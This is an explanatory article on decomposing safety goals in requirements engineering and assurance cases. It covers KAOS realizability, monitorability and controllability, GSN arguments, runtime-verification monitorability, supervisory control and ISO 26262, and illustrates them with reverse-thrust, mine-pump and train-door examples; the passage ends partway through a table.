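# Decomposing safety goals in assurance arguments: monitorability, controllability, and splitting by chain or by case

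## Safety goals, responsible agents and assurance arguments

A safety goal is a statement of what must hold in a system and its surroundings for people to be safe. Few safety goals can be ensured by a single component. Keeping trains apart, for instance, takes drivers, signals, track sensors and software. Engineers therefore split a safety goal into smaller goals until each belongs to one component or person able to ensure it. An assurance argument has a similar structure, but its purpose is to justify a claim about a system, for example that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. It breaks the claim into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. When the claim concerns safety, engineers call the argument and its evidence a safety case.

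The formal account of goals comes from KAOS, a method of requirements engineering (deciding what a system should do and which of its parts should do it) that Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues developed from the early 1990s. The name stands for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied", as van Lamsweerde explains in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*. Safety cases developed in British regulated industries. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces them to nuclear power, which used them from the 1950s and was legally required to from 1965, and to offshore oil, which adopted them after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way to diagram safety arguments, and KAOS was one of its influences, according to the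 SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021).

### One goal and the agents who might answer for it

After touchdown an airliner slows itself partly with reverse thrust, which turns the push of the engines forwards. Reverse thrust in flight could bring the aircraft down, so the controls keep it locked until the aircraft is on the ground. In 2002 Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, took a simplified version of the resulting safety goal as their opening example:

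MovingOnRunway ⇒ ○ ReverseThrustEnabled

The formula means that whenever the plane is moving on the runway, reverse thrust is available in the next state. It is a one-way implication, so it doesn't specify what happens in the air. Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, teach the same example with "if and only if", which also rules out reverse thrust everywhere else.

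The goal concerns a plane and a runway, but no agent is responsible for it yet. An agent is any active part of the system that can take responsibility for a goal, such as software, a sensor, an actuator or a person. Taking responsibility means restricting one's own behaviour so that the goal holds. Letier and van Lamsweerde name two candidates, the pilot and the autopilot software. The choice between them is a design decision, since making the pilot responsible results in a less automated system than making the autopilot responsible.

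The goals an agent can be responsible for depend on what it can monitor and control. The formal model gives each agent two separate lists of variables, monitored variables that it can observe directly and controlled variables that it sets directly. Any number of agents may monitor the same variable, but at most one may control it, so that two agents running at the same time cannot overwrite each other's values. If two agents need to set the same quantity, the analyst splits the variable in two. The autopilot controls whether reverse thrust is available, but it cannot be responsible for the goal as it stands because it receives no variable that tracks whether the plane is moving on the runway.

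Letier and van Lamsweerde get round this in two steps. They first replace the runway by the wheels. The goal becomes

WheelsTurning ⇒ ○ ReverseThrustEnabled

and the replacement rests on an assumption, MovingOnRunway ⇔ WheelsTurning, where the double arrow means that the two sides hold in exactly the same states. The autopilot cannot observe the wheels either. It can observe an electrical pulse from a sensor on the wheels, so the second step replaces the wheels by the pulse. Three statements now stand in place of the original goal:

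| Statement | Who answers for it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| MovingOnRunway ⇔ WheelsTurning | No agent | Assumption about tyres and runways |
| WheelsTurning ⇔ WheelsPulseOn | Wheel sensor | Accuracy goal: the signal agrees with the quantity it stands for |
| WheelsPulseOn ⇒ ○ ReverseThrustEnabled | Autopilot | Requirement on the software |

A programmer can implement only the last row. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde's 2001 survey of the field, calls a goal a requirement if a single software agent is responsible for it, and an assumption if a single agent in the software's environment is responsible for it. Software cannot enforce assumptions, which depend instead on regulations, training or the laws of physics.

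Van Lamsweerde uses train examples throughout his later overview. "The doors stay closed while the measured speed is non-zero" is a requirement on the train's control software. "Passengers get off when the doors open at their destination" is something the designers expect of people. "A train is moving if and only if its physical speed is non-zero" is a description of the world, and nobody is responsible for making it true. An analyst can renegotiate an expectation but has to take a true description as given. Both are domain assumptions, which are statements about the surroundings that the split relies on and the software cannot enforce.

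Terminology varies across the field. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) uses "requirement" for a condition on the environment, which is closer to what KAOS calls a goal. He uses "specification" for a statement that a programmer can implement without knowing anything more about the environment.

### Goals over time

Most safety goals concern what happens over time, and KAOS expresses them in temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of states. A state gives every variable a value at one moment. A history is a sequence of states, and a goal defines the set of histories in which the system behaves as it should. Five pieces of notation are enough for nearly everything that follows.

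| Notation | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| ○ P | P holds in the next state |
| ◊ P | P holds eventually: now or in some later state |
| ◊≤d P | P holds within d units of time |
| □ P | P holds always: now and in every later state |
| A ⇒ C | In every state, if A holds then C holds |

The last line abbreviates □ (A → C), where the thin arrow is the ordinary "if … then" applied to a single state. The next state is one smallest time unit ahead, and the analyst can make that unit as small as the application requires. The reverse-thrust goal therefore allows a delay of one time unit between the aircraft moving on the runway and reverse thrust being available.

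Two patterns recur. An Achieve goal demands that the system reach some target. Its usual form is P ⇒ ◊ T: whenever the trigger P holds, the target T follows eventually, or within a deadline if the formula has ◊≤d in place of ◊. "A train on one block of track reaches the next block within a set time" is an Achieve goal. A Maintain goal demands that a condition always hold, as in

MeasuredSpeed ≠ 0 ⇒ DoorsState = closed

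A Maintain goal to prevent something, such as a collision, is often called an Avoid goal. According to van Lamsweerde, Achieve goals generate behaviour, while Maintain goals restrict it.

The difference matters when checking a goal against a recording of the system. A single moment with the doors open at speed shows that the system has broken the Maintain goal. If an Achieve goal has no deadline, no finite recording can show a breach, because the system might still meet the goal after the recording ends. Adding a deadline solves this, because a recording that runs until the deadline can show whether the system met the goal in time.

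Goals about the next state can fall under either Maintain or Achieve, and usage varies. Letier and van Lamsweerde use Maintain for a goal that requires a mine pump's switch to be on in the state after a high-water signal. In his later overview, van Lamsweerde classifies formulas of the same form as "Immediate Achieve". The label doesn't affect which histories are acceptable, because the formula alone determines that.

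### What makes a split correct

Replacing a goal by subgoals and assumptions that together imply it is called refinement. van Lamsweerde gives three conditions for a set of subgoals G₁, …, Gₙ to refine a goal G correctly, given a body of domain properties and assumptions Dom:

- Completeness: G₁, …, Gₙ and Dom together imply G.
- Consistency: G₁, …, Gₙ and Dom do not contradict one another.
- Minimality: if any one subgoal is left out, the rest no longer imply G.

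Completeness matters most, because a missing subgoal means a missing requirement. Consistency is required because contradictory subgoals imply every statement, including the goal, so a set of subgoals that no system could meet would otherwise count as a valid decomposition. Minimality excludes subgoals that aren't needed to imply the goal.

The reverse-thrust split passes all three. If the plane is moving on the runway, the domain assumption implies that its wheels are turning. The sensor's accuracy goal then implies that the pulse is on, and the autopilot's requirement implies that reverse thrust is available in the next state, as the original goal requires. The derivation fails if either the accuracy goal or the autopilot's requirement is removed. The statements are also consistent, since an aircraft on a dry runway with a working sensor and a correct autopilot satisfies them all.

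Analysts build such a split from the top down by asking how a goal could be achieved, and from the bottom up by asking why a requirement is needed. In KAOS, the subgoals in an AND-refinement must all hold. A goal may also have several alternative refinements (an OR-refinement), any one of which is enough. Splitting stops when each remaining subgoal is the responsibility of a single agent.

The logic of the split doesn't establish that the assumptions are true. Letier and van Lamsweerde themselves point out that the assumption about wheels is too strong, because a plane can aquaplane on a wet runway, sliding on a film of water without its wheels turning as they should. The split is still logically valid when this happens, but the aircraft lacks reverse thrust when it needs it.

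The example is based on a real accident, but the textbook version simplifies what happened. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind. According to the investigators' 1994 report, excerpted in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the aircraft's computers unlocked reverse thrust when the shock absorbers of both main landing gear legs were compressed. The wheel brakes, rather than reverse thrust, depended on the wheels turning. The right leg touched down 770 metres past the start of the runway and the left leg nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The reversers and the spoilers (panels that reduce the wings' lift) began to work only then, and the wheel brakes about four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died. The investigators also faulted the crew for coming in fast and not breaking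 off the landing.

The software at Warsaw used a different signal from the wheel pulse, but it also acted on a stand-in for being on the ground, and for nine seconds that stand-in disagreed with the pilots' own impression. The accident also shows that the goal is vague. An aircraft that has touched the runway with one leg, and whose wings still carry much of its weight, is not clearly "moving on the runway". Somebody has to decide whether it counts before anyone can judge whether a sensor is correct.

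### The same shape as an argument

An assurance argument in GSN consists of shapes joined by arrows. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, contains a claim. This may confuse readers who know KAOS, where a goal is an aim. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how a claim breaks down into smaller ones. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to a piece of evidence. Ovals hold assumptions and justifications, and another shape gives context, such as a definition of the system or its operating conditions. The two kinds of arrow mean "supported by" and "in the context of".

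The sample argument in Origin Consulting (York)'s *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011) concerns an unnamed control system. Five of its nodes are enough to show the idea:

- A goal claims that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated every identified hazard.
- A strategy below it proposes to argue hazard by hazard.
- An assumption states that the list of hazards is complete.
- A subgoal claims that the probability of hazard H2 is below one in a million per year.
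- A solution cites a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a hazard to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

The sibling subgoals for the other two hazards are that the developers have eliminated H1 and that the probability of H3 is below one in a thousand per year. As the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group defines them, the arrows from the parent goal to these subgoals mean that if all the subgoals are true, they are enough to establish the parent. Rushby writes the same relation as a formula, p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ IMPLIES c, in which the p's are the premises of one step and c is its claim. The strategy node describes this inference and adds no claim. The working group stresses that drawing the arrows does not make the inference valid, and in practice many steps strongly support their claim without proving it.

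An assurance argument closely resembles a KAOS goal graph. In both, a parent sits above children that should imply it, with assumptions stated alongside. *Extending Argumentation to Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (Habli, Wu and colleagues, 2007) matches GSN strategies with what requirements engineers call satisfaction arguments, which explain why the requirements meet the goal, given what is true of the environment.

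Goal graphs and assurance arguments have different readers and uses, though. A goal graph is for people who are still designing. It can hold several rival refinements, such as one with the pilot in charge of reverse thrust and one with the autopilot, and each branch can end once a subgoal is assigned to an agent. An assurance argument justifies one particular design, finished or proposed, to developers, safety engineers, independent assessors and the authorities who certify the system. It must also support the claim that each agent does what it was assigned. For the autopilot, this means claiming that the software behaves as required, and an assessor will want to see tests or a proof. The accuracy of the wheel sensor must be supported by data on how often such sensors fail. The argument can include the assumption that wheels turn whenever a plane moves on a runway in an oval without support,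 which the notation allows, but an assessor who knows that wheels may not turn on a wet runway can object to it.

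## What it means to lack monitorability or controllability

The autopilot cannot be responsible for the reverse-thrust goal because it has no access to one of the facts the goal depends on. Letier and van Lamsweerde turn this kind of judgement into a formal test. A goal is realizable by an agent if the agent can ensure the goal with the variables it monitors and controls, without restricting behaviour more than the goal requires. A goal can fail this test for five reasons, including lack of monitorability and lack of controllability.

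### Exactly the runs the goal permits

The test needs a model of how an agent behaves. Letier and van Lamsweerde use a transition system with two parts. Init is the set of values that the agent's controlled variables may have at the start. Next is a rule that takes the history so far of the agent's own variables and gives the values that its controlled variables may have in the next state. For an agent *ag*:

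Init ⊆ State(Ctrl(ag))

Next ⊆ Path(Mon(ag) ∪ Ctrl(ag)) × State(Ctrl(ag))

Mon(ag) and Ctrl(ag) are the agent's monitored and controlled variables, State(V) is the set of all ways of giving values to the variables in V, and Path(V) is the set of all sequences of such states. The rule may allow the agent several next values but must always allow at least one, so the agent never gets stuck.

A transition system generates infinite sequences of system states, which are the agent's runs, written RUN(ag). A run gives a value to every variable in the system, including those the agent neither monitors nor controls. The transition system puts no limit on these other variables, so the runs cover everything the rest of the system might do. If HIST(G) is the set of histories that a goal G permits, the definition is short: G is realizable by an agent if and only if there is a transition system of this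 form with

RUN(ag) = HIST(G)

Letier and van Lamsweerde illustrate the definition with a standard textbook problem, a pump that controls the water level in a mine. A high-water sensor monitors the water level and controls a signal. A low-water sensor has a signal of its own. The pump controller monitors both signals and controls the pump's switch, but it neither monitors the water nor controls the pump's motor. One goal for the controller is

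HighWaterSignal = On ⇒ ○ PumpSwitch = On

The controller can realize the goal. Init allows either position of the switch. Next requires the switch to be On in the next state if the latest value of the signal is on, and otherwise allows either position. Suppose the signal is off, on, on and off in the first four states. The goal then requires the switch to be on in the third and fourth states and leaves it free in the first, second and fifth. Of the 32 possible sequences of switch positions over five states, the goal permits eight, and the transition system generates the same eight.

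Now put the water and the motor in place of the signal and the switch:

WaterLevel ≥ High ⇒ ○ PumpMotor = On

No transition system for the controller can satisfy this goal. Its rule cannot refer to the water level or set the motor, so its runs always include some in which the water is high and the motor stays off. In a working mine the switch does start the motor, but that is a fact about the wiring, which the definition does not take into account. An analyst who wants to rely on it has to state it separately as an actuation goal, just as the link between the water and the signal needs an accuracy goal.

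### Leaving the pump on forever

The controller's position is less obvious when the goal combines the water with the switch:

WaterLevel ≥ High ⇒ ○ PumpSwitch = On

The controller sets the switch but has no access to the water level. It can guarantee the goal all the same, by keeping the switch on forever. Its runs are then the histories that satisfy

○□ PumpSwitch = On

so the switch is on in every state after the first. Every one of these runs satisfies the goal, which means that RUN(ag) ⊆ HIST(G). The general rule for responsibility asks for no more than that. Realizability asks for equality, and equality fails. If the water is low, high, high and low in four successive states, the goal permits eight sequences of switch positions over five states, and the controller that never switches off produces only two of them.

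Even a more sophisticated controller could guarantee the goal only by keeping the pump on permanently. The controller cannot detect whether the water was high in the previous state, and its runs include both cases. If its rule ever allowed the switch to be off, then in at least one run the switch would be off when the goal requires it to be on. Keeping the pump on works only because the controller never uses its ability to turn the switch off.

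Inclusion would also allow some perverse assignments. If the high-water sensor were responsible for the goal that the switch be on in the state after a high-water signal, it could satisfy the goal by never sending the signal. No history would then violate the goal, but the mine would flood. Equality rules out this assignment because the goal also permits histories in which the signal comes on and the switch is on in the next state, and a sensor that never sends the signal produces none of them.

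Letier and van Lamsweerde describe their notion as the counterpart, for goals, of an earlier notion for programs. Abadi, Lamport and Wolper had called a program specification realizable if some program implements it. Their definition required only that the program's behaviors be included in those the specification allows, and it did not refer to monitored and controlled variables.

Equality applies to what the agent could do, so the test requires only that a suitable transition system exists. The finished agent may well be stricter. A real pump controller has to meet several goals at once, so its behaviour will usually be more restricted than any single goal requires.

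A safety engineer could still object that the condition is the wrong way round, because fail-safe design deliberately restricts behaviour more than necessary. A railway signal turns red when track detection fails, even if the line is clear, and a lift's brake clamps when the power fails, even if nothing else is wrong. Favaro's thesis on applying temporal logic to system safety lists the fail-safe principle as one of four basic safety principles and writes it as a temporal property. On this view, a controller that prevents flooding by running the pump too often has done its job, and inclusion is the right test.

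The objection has some force, because the equality condition bars the controller from responsibility for a goal that it can guarantee. To make the controller responsible, the analyst has to add a simple refinement step, replacing the goal with the stronger goal ○□ PumpSwitch = On. This goal implies the original, and the controller can realize it exactly.

In return, the over-restriction appears in the goal graph as a requirement that other people can read and dispute, perhaps with good reason. In the textbook versions of the mine pump, the pump must also stop when methane reaches a dangerous level, because a running motor could ignite the gas. Erring toward leaving the pump on therefore guards against flooding but raises the risk of an explosion. An analyst who had assigned the original goal on the basis of inclusion could easily miss this conflict, since that goal allows the pump to be off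 whenever the water is low.

Most fail-safe designs are less drastic than a pump that never stops, and the same method works for them. Suppose the sensor can also raise a fault flag, which the controller monitors. With ∨ for "or", the analyst can write

WaterLevel ≥ High ⇒ HighWaterSignal = On ∨ SensorFault = On

HighWaterSignal = On ∨ SensorFault = On ⇒ ○ PumpSwitch = On

Together these imply the goal about the water and the switch. The pump now sometimes runs when the water is low, as a fail-safe designer would want, and the controller still passes the equality test for its own requirement. Safety engineers have found realizability usable in practice. *Indirect Control Path Analysis and Goal Coverage Strategies* (Black and Koopman, 2008) applies realizable subgoals to safety goals for an elevator and a car.

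### Five reasons for failure

Nobody can check realizability by trying every possible transition system, so Letier and van Lamsweerde prove a theorem that replaces the search with five checks on the goal itself. The analyst first divides the goal's variables into two sets: C, the variables the goal is meant to constrain, and M, all the others. In an Achieve goal of the form P ⇒ ◊ T, the variables in C usually occur in the target T and those in M in the trigger P.

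The division records an intention that the formula alone does not determine. "If the signal is on, the switch is on in the next state" is logically equivalent to "if the switch will be off in the next state, the signal is off now", but only the first wording suggests that the switch is to be constrained.

A goal is unrealizable by an agent if and only if at least one of these conditions holds, where ⊈ means "is not contained in":

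- Lack of monitorability: M ⊈ Mon(ag) ∪ Ctrl(ag). The goal depends on a variable that the agent neither monitors nor controls.
- Lack of controllability: C ⊈ Ctrl(ag). The goal constrains a variable that the agent does not control.
- Reference to the future: the goal constrains some variable in C in terms of later values of variables in M.
- External unachievability: some condition B on variables in M that the goal does not constrain makes the goal impossible to achieve. In symbols, B ⊨ ¬G, where B is not itself a contradiction.
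- Unbounded achievement: the agent can put off achieving the goal forever without breaking it at any finite point.

The variables an agent controls count towards monitorability because the agent needs no sensor for what it sets itself. For example, if a lamp must light up in the state after the pump switch goes on, a controller that sets both the lamp and the switch lacks neither monitorability nor controllability.

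The two conditions about variables are easy to apply. The table gives the results for the goals discussed so far and one more that completes the set.

| Goal | Agent | What the agent lacks |
|---|---|---|
| HighWaterSignal = On ⇒ ○ PumpSwitch = On | Pump controller | Nothing |
| WaterLevel ≥ High ⇒ ○ PumpSwitch = On | Pump controller | Monitorability |
| HighWaterSignal = On ⇒ ○ PumpMotor = On | Pump controller | Controllability |
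| WaterLevel ≥ High ⇒ ○ PumpMotor = On | Pump controller | Both |
| WaterLevel ≥ High ⇒ ○ PumpSwitch = On | High-water sensor | Controllability |
| MovingOnRunway ⇒ ○ ReverseThrustEnabled | Autopilot | Monitorability |

One goal appears in the table twice, once for the sensor, which has access to the water but not the switch, and once for the controller, which has access to the switch but not the water. A gap is specific to a goal and an agent, so it makes no sense to call a goal unmonitorable without naming the agent. Two agents with different gaps may be able to ensure a goal together, so an analyst can often repair a gap by splitting the goal by chain or by case.

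An agent can have access to every variable it needs and still fail. Reference to the future is one way. Letier and van Lamsweerde take an example from a railway crossing: if no train will be in the crossing during the next *d* units of time, the gate should be open. The goal is there for the convenience of motorists. To meet it exactly, the gate controller would have to know now where the trains will be later, and a rule that works from past values cannot supply that, however good the sensors are. (The controller has other gaps too. It cannot monitor whether a train is in the crossing, and it controls only the signal sent to the gate.)

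A less obvious case is a goal that links two variables in the same state, such as "whenever the train is moving, its doors are closed". The rule Next sets the controlled variables for the next state using values that already exist, so it can make the doors respond to movement one state later but not in the same state. Letier and van Lamsweerde call this a synchronization problem and treat it as a special case of reference to the future.

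Taken strictly, this condition rules out many goals, including van Lamsweerde's own example of a software requirement, that the doors stay closed while the measured speed is non-zero. That requirement links a monitored and a controlled variable in the same state. So does the accuracy goal for the wheel sensor, WheelsTurning ⇔ WheelsPulseOn, which Letier and van Lamsweerde describe as realizable by the sensor. A real sensor lags slightly behind the wheel, and the paper allows for accuracy goals with delays and tolerances. The lag hardly matters for the wheel pulse, but it can matter for the train doors, because a train that closes its doors in response to movement has already moved with them open. A better design would have the software lock the doors before it lets the train start.

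A goal is externally unachievable when circumstances can arise that no behaviour of the agent can make up for, as when a dispatcher must send an ambulance from nearby and none is free. Two goals that are each achievable alone may also be unachievable together. For example, the pump controller may have to switch the pump on after a high-water signal and off after a low-water signal. If a faulty sensor causes both signals to be on at once, the two goals require the switch to be both on and off in the next state. Their conjunction is then externally unachievable, with "both signals are on" as the condition B. Someone has to rule this situation out by assumption or decide which signal takes priority.

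Unbounded achievement affects Achieve goals without a deadline, such as

HighWaterSignal = On ⇒ ◊ PumpSwitch = On

The controller monitors the signal and controls the switch, and it could satisfy the goal by switching the pump on at once. That would be more restrictive than the goal requires, since the goal permits any finite delay. But no transition system can permit every finite delay and also rule out an infinite one. To permit every finite delay, it must allow the switch to stay off for one more step, however many steps have passed. Because a transition system constrains only one step at a time, it then also allows the run in which the switch stays off forever, which violates the goal. A deadline removes this difficulty, because Next can take into account the time since the signal and require the controller to switch the pump on when the deadline arrives.

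Letier and van Lamsweerde word this condition slightly differently, saying that the goal does not constrain the agent's finite behaviour. That wording is a little too narrow for one of their own examples, the pattern P ⇒ Q U T, in which Q must hold until T does. This goal does constrain finite behaviour, because Q must not lapse before T holds. It is unrealizable because the agent can keep Q true and postpone T forever.

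A goal with none of these five faults is always realizable, so the list is complete. The paper sketches the proof, and Letier's doctoral thesis gives it in full. If the agent lacks neither monitorability nor controllability, the goal amounts to a relation between histories of the variables the agent can use and histories of the variables it sets. If the goal does not refer to the future, the agent can apply this relation step by step, using only past values. If there is no external unachievability, at least one permitted value is available at every step. If there is also no unbounded achievement, a run that never breaks the goal at a finite point satisfies the whole goal. The relation therefore defines a transition system whose runs are the permitted histories.

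This completeness result assumes idealized agents. The rule Next may depend on the entire past and be arbitrarily complex, so a realizable goal could still need more memory or computing time than any real controller has. Agents in the model also don't break down or get tired, whereas a real pilot with all the right instruments and levers may be too busy to use them in time. The theorem also doesn't imply that the known repairs are complete. Letier and van Lamsweerde give repairs for each of the five conditions but say that other repairs may exist.

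### Monitorability in runtime verification

Runtime verification researchers use "monitorability" differently. They write programs, called monitors, that read the events of a running system and report whether it satisfies or violates a specification. They usually assume that the monitor receives every event the specification mentions. In their sense, monitorability concerns whether a finite number of events can ever be enough for a verdict.

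*What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2011) gives the classical definition, which comes from Pnueli and Zaks. A finite recording settles a property positively if every continuation of it satisfies the property, and negatively if no continuation does. The property is monitorable if every finite recording can be extended to a finite recording that settles it. Until the property is settled, the monitor outputs a question mark.

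Suppose the high-water sensor has to send a test pulse infinitely often:

□◊ TestPulse

This goal has only one variable, which anyone at the other end of the wire can observe, but no finite recording can show whether the goal is met. After any recording, the sensor could still fall silent for good, even if it has sent a million pulses, and so violate the goal. It could also satisfy the goal by starting again and never stopping, even if it has been silent for a year. Falcone and colleagues give "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgement" as an example of the same kind. *Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) uses an almost identical example to explain why some specifications cannot be monitored.

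The sensor controls the test pulse, so it does not lack monitorability in Letier and van Lamsweerde's sense. Conversely, a controller can lack monitorability for a goal that is easy to check from a recording. For example, one goal requires the pump motor to be on in the state after the water is high. The pump controller has access to neither variable, but an inspector with a record of both can identify when the system violated the goal.

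| Goal | Does the agent have access to what the goal depends on? | Can a finite recording settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| WaterLevel ≥ High ⇒ ○ PumpMotor = On | No (pump controller) | Yes, if the system breaks it |
| □◊ TestPulse | Yes (high-water sensor) | No |

Every goal that an agent can realize is monitorable by the classical definition. A transition system restricts behaviour one step at a time, so any breach of such a goal must occur at a particular step, which an observer with access to all the variables can detect. But some monitorable goals are not realizable. "The pump is on at least once", or ◊ PumpSwitch = On, is monitorable because a recording shows that the goal has been met as soon as the pump comes on. The controller cannot realize it, because it could forever delay switching the pump on.

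A property can be monitorable by the classical definition even if its monitor may never reach a verdict. Falcone and colleagues start with the requirement that every request be acknowledged, and add the condition that nobody may send two requests in a row without an acknowledgement. The property is now monitorable because two requests in a row would violate it, and this could happen after any recording. But if the users never send two requests in a row, the monitor's output remains a question mark, even if one request goes unanswered for years. The added condition doesn't make it any easier to find out whether an outstanding request will be answered.

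Falcone and colleagues were dissatisfied with such verdicts and proposed another definition. Their example is the requirement that *p* always hold or *q* eventually hold. Consider two executions, each two events long, in which *q* never holds. In the first, *p* holds both times; in the second, *p* holds only the first time. If both executions stopped there, the first would satisfy the requirement and the second would not. A classical monitor gives both the same question mark, since *q* might still hold later. Falcone and colleagues want a monitor to distinguish executions that are acceptable so far from those that are not.

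Aceto and colleagues conclude that the more people expect of a monitor, the fewer specifications generally count as monitorable. Their strictest definition requires a monitor to report every satisfaction and every violation. The rule that the pump switch be on in the state after a high-water signal fails this test, because no finite recording can show that the controller will obey the rule forever. A weaker definition, which they call partial monitorability, requires that the monitor never give a wrong verdict and that it catch either all violations or all satisfactions. The pump rule passes because a monitor can catch every violation, which is usually what an engineer wants to know about a safety goal.

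### Controllability in control theory and in road vehicles

Safety engineers are likely to come across at least two other technical meanings of "controllability". One comes from supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded in the 1980s. The theory describes a machine or process, called the plant, by the sequences of events it can produce. A supervisor observes the events and can prevent some of them, such as "pump starts". Others, such as "methane alarm", are uncontrollable, meaning that the supervisor cannot prevent them.

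A specification K is a set of acceptable event sequences. Ramadge and Wonham call it controllable if an uncontrollable event can never lead from acceptable behaviour to unacceptable behaviour. Let pre(K) be the set of all beginnings of sequences in K, Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events, and L the set of finite sequences that the plant can produce. The condition is then

pre(K)Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ pre(K)

Whenever the plant can extend any acceptable beginning with an uncontrollable event, the result must also be an acceptable beginning.

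"The pump never starts while the methane alarm is on" meets the condition, because the supervisor can prevent the pump from starting. "The methane alarm never goes off while the pump is running" does not meet it, because the pump is allowed to run, and once it is running the supervisor cannot prevent the alarm from going off. Letier and van Lamsweerde would not call this a lack of controllability if the goal is meant to constrain the pump, because the supervisor controls the pump. The difficulty is that the supervisor would have to stop the pump before the alarm goes off, which is closer to what they call reference to the future.

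The theory also treats over-restriction differently. When a specification is not controllable, Ramadge and Wonham look for the largest part of it that is, and accept a supervisor that keeps the plant within that part. For the methane specification, if the alarm can go off at any time, the largest controllable part consists of the sequences in which the pump never starts. The mine therefore floods, even though the supervisor is as permissive as it can be.

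Runtime enforcement, in which a monitor corrects a program's behaviour as well as checking it, involves a similar compromise. Falcone and colleagues list two usual conditions: the corrected sequence of events must satisfy the property, and the monitor should change the original sequence as little as possible. Both fields thus accept inclusion, which Letier and van Lamsweerde reject as a test of responsibility, but combine it with a search for the least restrictive behaviour available.

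The other meaning comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. The standard rates the controllability of a hazardous event by whether the driver or other people involved could avoid harm by reacting in time. The ratings run from C0, for events that are generally controllable, to C3, for those that are difficult or impossible to control. According to the standard's guidance, at least 99 per cent of drivers or other road users should be able to avoid harm from an event rated C1, and at least 90 per cent from one rated C2.

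Engineers combine this rating with ratings for severity (how bad the harm would be) and exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event would be dangerous). The three ratings together determine an integrity level from A to D, which sets how strict the development process has to be. If severity and exposure have the highest ratings, a controllability rating of C3 leads to level D, the strictest, while C1 leads only to level B.

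Controllability in ISO 26262 is a matter of degree and concerns what people can do after something has gone wrong. In Letier and van Lamsweerde's sense, an agent either has controllability for a goal or doesn't, depending on which variables it sets when everything works. For example, a brake controller that sets the brake pressure has controllability in their sense for a goal about brake pressure. If it fails at motorway speed, the failure may still receive the worst controllability rating under ISO 26262, because the driver may have no other way to stop the car.

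## How these gaps enter safety requirements

A well-written safety goal nearly always fails the realizability test when an analyst first tries to assign it to software. The goal concerns things that can hurt people, such as a plane on a runway or water in a mine, whereas software reads signals and issues commands. Writing the goal about signals from the start would avoid this gap, but then nobody could check whether the signals reliably indicate the state of the plane or the water.

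### Four variables and shared phenomena

Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, keep the quantities in the world apart from the data in the computer. Their four-variable model, applied here to train doors, looks like this:

| Variable | Meaning | Train example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored (m) | A quantity in the world that the system should measure | The train's physical speed |
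| Input (i) | A data item that the software reads | The measured speed |
| Output (o) | A data item that the software produces | The door command |
| Controlled (c) | A quantity in the world that the system should set | Whether the doors are closed |

Five relations connect these variables:

- NAT contains the combinations of m and c that nature and existing equipment allow.
- REQ contains the combinations of m and c that the new system should allow.
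- IN describes how the sensors turn m into i.
- SOF describes how the software computes o from i.
- OUT describes how the actuators turn o into c.

The software is acceptable if every set of values that satisfies NAT, IN, SOF and OUT also satisfies REQ. REQ and SOF share no variables, so a programmer cannot implement REQ directly, however carefully it is written.

"Monitored" has a wider meaning here than in KAOS, where an agent monitors only what it observes directly. In KAOS terms, the speed sensor monitors the physical speed, and the software monitors the measured speed. Letier and van Lamsweerde say their model extends the four variables to 2N variables, with one monitored and one controlled set for each of N agents.

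Analysts need to take particular care with NAT because Parnas and Madey allow designers to assume that values of m outside it will never occur. If an analyst records "a plane moving on the runway has turning wheels" as a fact of nature, the designers may ignore a plane that slides without its wheels turning.

Michael Jackson, who distinguished requirements from specifications, describes the same boundary in terms of shared phenomena. A phenomenon is an event, a state or a value. Two parts of the world share it if one controls it and the other observes it. For instance, the wheel sensor and the autopilot share the electrical pulse, but the autopilot does not share the plane's movement along the runway.

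Jackson uses the term "connection domain" for a sensor or actuator that stands between the software and the rest of the world. According to *The Six-Variable Model* (Ulfat-Bunyadi, Meis and Heisel, 2016), he recommends drawing connection domains only if they are unreliable. Leaving out the rest keeps diagrams small, but it also removes the place where a reader might have questioned their reliability.

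### Six variables

Even a perfectly accurate sensor may measure a different quantity from the one that matters. Parnas and Madey concede in a footnote that a system often cannot monitor or control exactly the quantities its users care about, and has to use related ones. They still recommend writing the requirements about the quantities of interest, because the documents are usually clearest that way.

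Ulfat-Bunyadi and colleagues define separate variables for the quantities of interest. Referenced variables (r) are those someone originally wanted to observe, and desired variables (d) are those someone originally wanted to influence. The monitored and controlled variables are those that the chosen sensors can measure and the chosen actuators can influence, respectively.

Their example is adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at the driver's chosen speed while keeping a safe distance from cars ahead in the same lane. The referenced variables include the lanes of both cars, but no sensor in the example measures a lane. A long-range radar measures how far to the side the car ahead is. Other sensors measure the car's own wheel speed, steering angle, sideways acceleration and rate of turn, which the software uses to predict the car's course. It compares that course with the radar measurement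 to estimate whether the two cars are in the same lane. The estimate could easily be wrong where a bend begins, since the car ahead is already turning and the car behind is not.

A four-variable document for this system would list relative position and course but not lanes. Ulfat-Bunyadi and colleagues worry mainly about reuse. If the next model of the car has a stereo camera that detects lanes, its developers cannot tell from the document which of the old measurements they still need.

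The model also shows how many separate statements a requirement depends on. Applied to reverse thrust, it gives five:

| Link | Reverse-thrust example | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| m reflects r | If the plane is moving on the runway, its wheels are turning | No agent |
| i corresponds to m | If the wheels are turning, the pulse is on | Wheel sensor |
| The software produces o from i | If the pulse is on, the software sends the unlock command | Autopilot |
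| o results in c | The command releases the locks | Lock actuator |
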